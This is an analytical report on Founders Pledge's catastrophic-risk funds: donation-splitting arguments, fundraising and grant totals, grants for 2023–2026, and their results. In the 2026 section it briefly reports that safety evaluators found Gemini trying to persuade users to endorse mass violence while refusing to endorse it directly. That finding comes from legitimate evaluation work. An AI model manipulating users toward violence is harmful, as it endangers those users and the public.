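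Bo expects powerful AI to work quite differently from today's systems, so current safety research may be of little use. Powerful AI might also arrive by surprise and leave little time for a very expensive effort to make it safe. Bo expects good investment returns and values future people as much as present ones. Bo therefore gives 80% to the PPF, but puts 20% into the GCR Fund because a war between the US and China would damage later cooperation on technology.

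Carol is torn between two moral views and thinks each is 50% likely to be right. On the first, only people who already exist matter, and reducing catastrophic risks is the best way to save them. On the second, the long-term future matters overwhelmingly, and most of the threats to it lie in the coming centuries. Carol splits the money equally between the two funds.

Founders Pledge raises an obvious problem with all three splits. If a donor thinks the GCR Fund will do even 2% more good per dollar than the PPF, giving everything to the GCR Fund would do the most good on average. Founders Pledge replies that such an estimate is unlikely to be robust.

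That reply does not work as it stands, because uncertainty about an estimate does not change which fund has the higher average. Suppose a dollar to the GCR Fund does 10 units of good if Alex is right about AI and 4 if Alex is wrong, while a dollar to the PPF does 4 if Alex is right and 10 if Alex is wrong. If Alex is 80% confident, the GCR Fund averages 8.8 units and the PPF 5.2. Alex's split averages 8.08, about 8% less than giving everything to the GCR Fund, but it does 5.2 units of good instead of 4 if Alex is wrong. The split is reasonable for someone who dislikes the risk of achieving little, but it does not maximise expected value.

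Splitting a donation as insurance gives up little expected good when the funds are close. If one fund is 2% better, an even split gives up about 1%. The loss is larger when one fund is much better, so the donor then has less reason to split.

Large donors have a better argument for splitting their gifts between the two funds, because the value of an extra dollar usually falls as a fund grows. A gift of $1,000 barely changes either fund, but $5 million would more than double the PPF. A founder giving that much might fully fund the best opportunities at one fund and then do more good by giving the rest to the other.

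Carol's case is different because the two moral views may have no common scale. If they don't, there is no single expected value to maximise, and giving each view half the budget is a sensible compromise. If they do, the view that the future matters overwhelmingly will probably outweigh the other, and Carol should give everything to the fund it favours.

Founders Pledge also argues that the funds help each other. In a pandemic, for example, the GCR Fund's managers could tell the PPF's committee which organisations to support. This is a good reason for both funds to exist, but it does not require any donor to support both.

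### What faster AI progress changes

AI has advanced faster since 2022 than many experts expected, largely through bigger and better-trained versions of the same kind of system. This supports Alex's beliefs that powerful AI is close and that it will resemble current models. It does not show that Alex is right to be optimistic about safety research or military agreements. Shorter timelines also make some of the GCR Fund's projects less useful, since a dialogue that takes ten years to build trust may do so too late.

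Bo's position has weakened more. It now looks less likely that powerful AI will need a fundamentally different approach, as Bo believed. Bo's fear that it will arrive suddenly looks more plausible, but no longer supports saving, because money needs decades to grow. If the emergency comes within a few years, the PPF will have only a few million dollars to spend on it. Bo should probably move a large share to the GCR Fund, or to other AI safety work that can use the money now.

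Some reasons for patience remain. Humanity may get through the arrival of powerful AI and face other dangers afterwards, when savings would still be useful. The PPF's shares might also rise sharply in value if AI makes companies more profitable, though the committee would have to sell them and spend the proceeds in time.

Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that some donors were reconsidering patient philanthropy because of AI. It advised donors who see AI as more urgent to hedge by supporting both the PPF and more immediate work. That advice suits donors who are unsure about AI timelines, but the ten-year calculation favors the GCR Fund for those who are confident that timelines are short.

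### Two funds in one programme

Founders Pledge now presents the GCR Fund and the Patient Philanthropy Fund (PPF) as parts of its GCR Program, which also includes members' direct gifts to projects that its researchers recommend. The programme page divides the research into great-power conflict and nuclear risk, AI, biosecurity, and an experimental portfolio. The programme's emphasis on cooperation between great powers fits the GCR Fund better than the PPF, which is not committed to any particular risk.

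The funds have not merged, and the PPF's committee keeps control of its own money.

Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports $10.8 million in contributions to the programme in 2025, a total that combines money for immediate use with savings that may be held for decades. About $8.3 million of it went to the GCR Fund, leaving roughly $2.5 million for the PPF and direct gifts together.

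The global health programme received far more, $124.9 million, but less than a fifth of that went through the Catalytic Impact and Rapid Response funds. Members and other large donors gave most of the rest directly to charities. In the GCR Program, about three-quarters of the money went through the GCR Fund, so its manager's choices matter more to the programme.

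## How much has the fund raised and granted, and for what?

By the end of 2025 the GCR Fund had received $10.9 million, about three-quarters of it in 2025, and had granted $3.6 million. These are unaudited figures from Founders Pledge.

| Period | Contributed | Granted | Granted as a share of gifts | Advised grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $534,688 | $322,170 | 60% | $5.51 million |
| 2024 (by subtraction) | $2,138,649 | $1,574,775 | 74% | No total found |
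| 2025 | $8,252,884 | $1,676,315 | 20% | No total found |
| All time through 2025 | $10,926,221 | $3,573,260 | 33% | No total found |

The 2023 row comes from Founders Pledge's review of that year, and the 2025 and all-time rows come from its 2025 report on the fund. The 2024 row is the all-time totals minus 2023 and 2025, so it includes any gifts from the last weeks of 2022. On 3 December 2025 the fund had $7,463,410 available, about $110,000 more than all gifts minus all grants. Founders Pledge attributes the difference to exchange rates and spending planned for the rest of the month.

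Advised grants, which outside donors pay, far exceeded the fund's own grants in 2023. The Founders Pledge page on the fund lists three advised grants worth $5.7 million, the latest dated January 2024. Either the managers now work mainly through the fund, or Founders Pledge has stopped adding to the list.

### Conflicting totals for the early years

Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, which reviews the fund's work up to about the end of 2024, gives higher totals of $5.1 million contributed and $2.1 million granted to 12 organisations and projects. Subtraction from the other source's figures gives only $2.67 million received and $1.90 million granted by the end of 2024. The two sources therefore differ by $2.4 million on contributions but only $0.2 million on grants.

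Co-funding could account for only $0.2 million of the difference in gifts, leaving $2.2 million unexplained. If Founders Pledge counted money that members paid directly towards a shared grant, both totals would rise by the same amount.

A later cut-off date fits better because *Reducing global risks* mentions the Stargate data-centre project, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. The text probably belongs with Founders Pledge's *10 Year Impact Report* (2025), which covers June 2015 to March 2025. If so, the fund received about $2.4 million and granted about $0.2 million in the first three months of 2025.

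The growth of the wider GCR Program also supports the March cut-off. Founders Pledge reports that giving to the programme, which includes gifts outside the fund, grew by 277% in 2025, to $10.8 million. This implies about $2.9 million in 2024. If the fund had received $5.1 million by the end of 2024, about $4.6 million of it would have come in that year, more than the whole programme received. Founders Pledge has not confirmed the March cut-off, but it is the most likely explanation.

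It is unclear how many people gave the $8.25 million that the GCR Fund received in 2025. In its audited accounts for 2024, Founders Pledge says that a small number of donors provide most of the money for its recommended projects, and calls this dependence a significant risk. A few large gifts may also explain why the GCR Fund's income nearly quadrupled in a year, in which case it could fall just as sharply.

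### Early grants: protective equipment and diplomacy

In 2023 the Founders Pledge community granted $30.3 million to charities working to reduce global risks. The fund's grants made up about 1.1% of that total. One of its first grants went to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for a one-year project on the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Ruhl had used the idea of this agreement as the main example when announcing the fund.

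Several early grants concerned pandemics. According to Giving What We Can, the fund supported a multi-year effort by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to get "pandemic-proof" protective equipment into the Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's emergency store of medical supplies. It also paid for the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity's 2024 workshop on such equipment in Southeast Asia, and supported SecureBio, which develops technology and policies against extreme biological risks. Work on protective equipment doesn't depend on predicting the next pandemic, because a good mask is useful against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones.

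The fund's largest known project of 2024 was the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which Founders Pledge designed with the US National Academy of Sciences and supported with $429,000. Current and former policymakers had complained that nobody had an overview of the many unofficial dialogues between the US, Russia and China. Some talks duplicated each other, while some subjects were neglected. The Conclave is a twice-yearly forum where officials and the organisers of such talks can share information. Founders Pledge says it has since attracted other funders, which is some evidence that outsiders find it useful.

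In December 2024 the managers also began developing a project with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on AI competition between the US and China. The fund and a group of donors together gave $300,000. Carnegie was to advise AI companies and officials, host Track II talks, and try to build safety into any future partnership between AI companies and the state.

### The ten grants of 2025

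| Recipient | Amount | Work | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNS and AEI | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war | Nuclear |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | A new dialogue between US, Chinese and Russian experts | Nuclear |
| CNAS | $250,000 | Talks on AI between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | AI |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and its biological risks | AI |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | A government placement for work on AI and biosecurity | AI |
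| Institute for Security and Technology (IST) | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on superintelligence | AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy (ACONA) | $100,000 | Teaching arms control negotiators about AI | AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 articles on AI and a year's salary for one journalist | AI |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials on existing US-China AI talks | AI |
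| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Private channels between nuclear rivals | Nuclear |

The seven grants centred on AI come to about $990,000, or 59% of the total, and the three nuclear grants come to about $690,000. This division by subject is not Founders Pledge's own, and some grants could go in either group. The CNS-AEI project, for example, also studies how AI agents might affect negotiations.

Founders Pledge instead sorts the grants by method. Six grants worth $930,000 went to diplomatic channels, $500,000 went to research and journalism, and the other $250,000 went to building expertise. Founders Pledge says philanthropists give at most $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the US. If that is right, the six grants equal at least 23% of a typical year's giving, so the fund's claim to be one of the largest funders in this field is plausible.

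The CNAS dialogue is an odd fit for a fund that wants to ease rivalry between great powers. Founders Pledge reasons that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the production of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, so effective rules for AI need their cooperation. But the agenda includes export controls, which the US uses to keep advanced chips from China. Closer coordination on those controls might make AI rules easier to enforce, but it might also make China less willing to agree to any such rules.

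No grant in 2025 was for biosecurity alone. Three of the AI grants, to INHR, CNAS and the Institute for Progress, covered biological risks, but the fund seems to have made no new grants for protective equipment.

### More AI in 2026

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling $1,164,600. Members of the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000 of this directly, so the fund paid about $965,000.

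Three of the grants are for evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The EU AI Office was due to gain the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce rules on the most advanced models, but Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the means to test for some of the risks, especially manipulation.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, received $400,000 from the fund and $100,000 from the community to develop manipulation tests for a consortium working with the Office. In an earlier test, FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse it when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

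Apart Research, another nonprofit, received $100,000 from the fund and $100,000 from the community for a six-month task force on the same problem. The Founders Pledge list of grants dates both the FAR.AI and Apart payments to June, less than nine weeks before the deadline. The grants were quick by philanthropic standards, but late if they were meant to shape the tests.

The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, because they often do not record the conditions. The coalition wrote a common format for reporting results, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted it.

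The other two grants fund political work and coordination. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute, which Founders Pledge fears could lose political support. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received about $300,000 to run groups in which roughly 130 organisations share information and plan joint responses to events such as the release of a powerful new AI model. Founders Pledge gives two amounts for this grant, $301,600 and $295,960, perhaps because of a currency conversion.

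FAR.AI and CLTR had already received much larger sums through Founders Pledge. The audited accounts show £1.43 million for FAR.AI in 2023 and £1.46 million for CLTR in 2024, each more than the fund's total grants that year. Most of that money must have come from elsewhere, probably members' donor-advised funds. Organisations with that much support might have raised $100,000 without the fund. The EvalEval grant looks more likely to have paid for something that would not otherwise have happened.

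Founders Pledge still describes cooperation between great powers as the idea that unites the programme, but none of the five grants pays for talks between rival powers. Tests for a European regulator have little to do with such cooperation. They fit better with Founders Pledge's newer argument for funding AI work, that AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

The fund returned to nuclear diplomacy in October 2026 with three grants totalling $250,000:

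- $100,000 for the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, which involve the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute;
- $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war, through US-China discussions and a US-Russia exercise about a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon;
- $70,000 to assess whether an independent centre could pool data on objects in orbit, so that governments do not mistake an accident for an attack on the satellites that help control nuclear weapons.

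Together with the earlier grants, this brings the fund's known spending in 2026 to about $1.21 million by early November. The five AI grants make up about four-fifths of that total. Founders Pledge has been advertising matched donations for its end-of-year appeal, but it has not said how much the fund has raised in 2026.

### Is the money moving too slowly?

In 2025 the fund granted about a fifth of what it received. Founders Pledge says that much of the money arrived late in the year, and that it will spend the vast majority of the fund over "the coming quarters".

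Late gifts are probably only part of the explanation. If the higher totals run to March 2025, the fund held about $3 million by then. It granted about $1.5 million over the next nine months. Even without another gift, it would have ended the year with about half of that March balance unspent.

The known grants of 2026 do not yet fulfil the promise either. They amount to about 16% of the $7.46 million the fund held in December 2025. At that pace, the money would last about five years even without new donations. Founders Pledge may have made grants it has not listed or committed money for later years, and the nuclear consortium's second round could add to the total before the end of winter. But reaching "the vast majority" would require several million dollars more.

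Founders Pledge has reasonable grounds for keeping some money back. It wants to be able to respond to a sudden crisis, and a manager who rushes to empty an account may fund weak projects. The field is also small. If philanthropists give only a few million dollars a year to all of unofficial US diplomacy, a single fund cannot add $7 million at once and expect each dollar to do as much good as before. The leadership changes in 2025 and 2026 may also have slowed spending.

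The last of these reasons should be temporary, but the size of the field is a more lasting problem. Founders Pledge raises money by arguing that good projects are short of funds. If it struggles to find enough projects worth funding, another donation is worth less than that argument suggests. A donor considering a large gift should ask how much of the current balance Founders Pledge has already committed.

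### Why Giving What We Can dropped its recommendation

Giving What We Can used to recommend the GCR Fund because Founders Pledge, which looks for high-impact charities, manages it. It stopped under the same rule about evaluators that led it to stop recommending the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Giving What We Can seems not to have investigated Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks, so the change is not a negative finding about the fund.

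Giving What We Can's platform still accepts donations for the fund. A programme qualifies if public information suggests that it works on an important problem and takes a reasonably promising approach. This is a much lower bar than a recommendation, and Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities itself. Its earlier recommendation of the fund was based on Founders Pledge's reputation, not a separate study of the grants, so it was less informative for donors than it might have seemed.

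### What have the grants achieved?

Most of the results that Founders Pledge reports are meetings, publications and new organisations. Some of the clearest did not come from the fund's own money. An outside donor paid for the Pacific Forum to resume in-person US-China nuclear talks after about five years. Another grant, on which the managers only advised, helped launch IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that has released a free tool for checking synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Members gave $160,000 directly for talks that the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center held in Beijing in October 2023, where scholars made recommendations for the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi the following month.

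Global Shield's work on the review of continuity plans is still the best evidence of a policy change that the fund helped to pay for. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* also credits Global Shield with action in Congress that led to RAND's assessment of catastrophic risks. This is doubtful, because in 2022, before Global Shield launched, Congress had already passed a law requiring the government to assess these risks.

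Founders Pledge has reported fewer results from other grants so far. It says the fund "advocated for" protective equipment in national stockpiles, but it does not report that any government bought more equipment or adopted the incidents agreement that CNAS studied. The 2025 grants are recent, and a dialogue may take years to affect policy. Even a successful dialogue is hard for outsiders to recognise, because participants usually keep the discussions private and outsiders cannot observe a war that was prevented.

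Founders Pledge does not seem to have published a cost-effectiveness estimate for the fund as a whole. It calls INHR's dialogues "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international discussion of AI and biological risks, but gives no number. It does estimate the number of lives saved by its emergency health fund. Founders Pledge also calculates that every dollar given for its running costs in 2025 moved $31.10 to charity, but this figure covers the whole organisation and measures money moved, not reduction in risk.

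The AI evaluation grants should be easier to judge than the dialogues. Outsiders can check whether the EU AI Office uses the new tests, whether companies change their models in response, and whether other laboratories adopt EvalEval's format. Google changed Gemini in response to FAR.AI's work, but that work came before the fund's grant.
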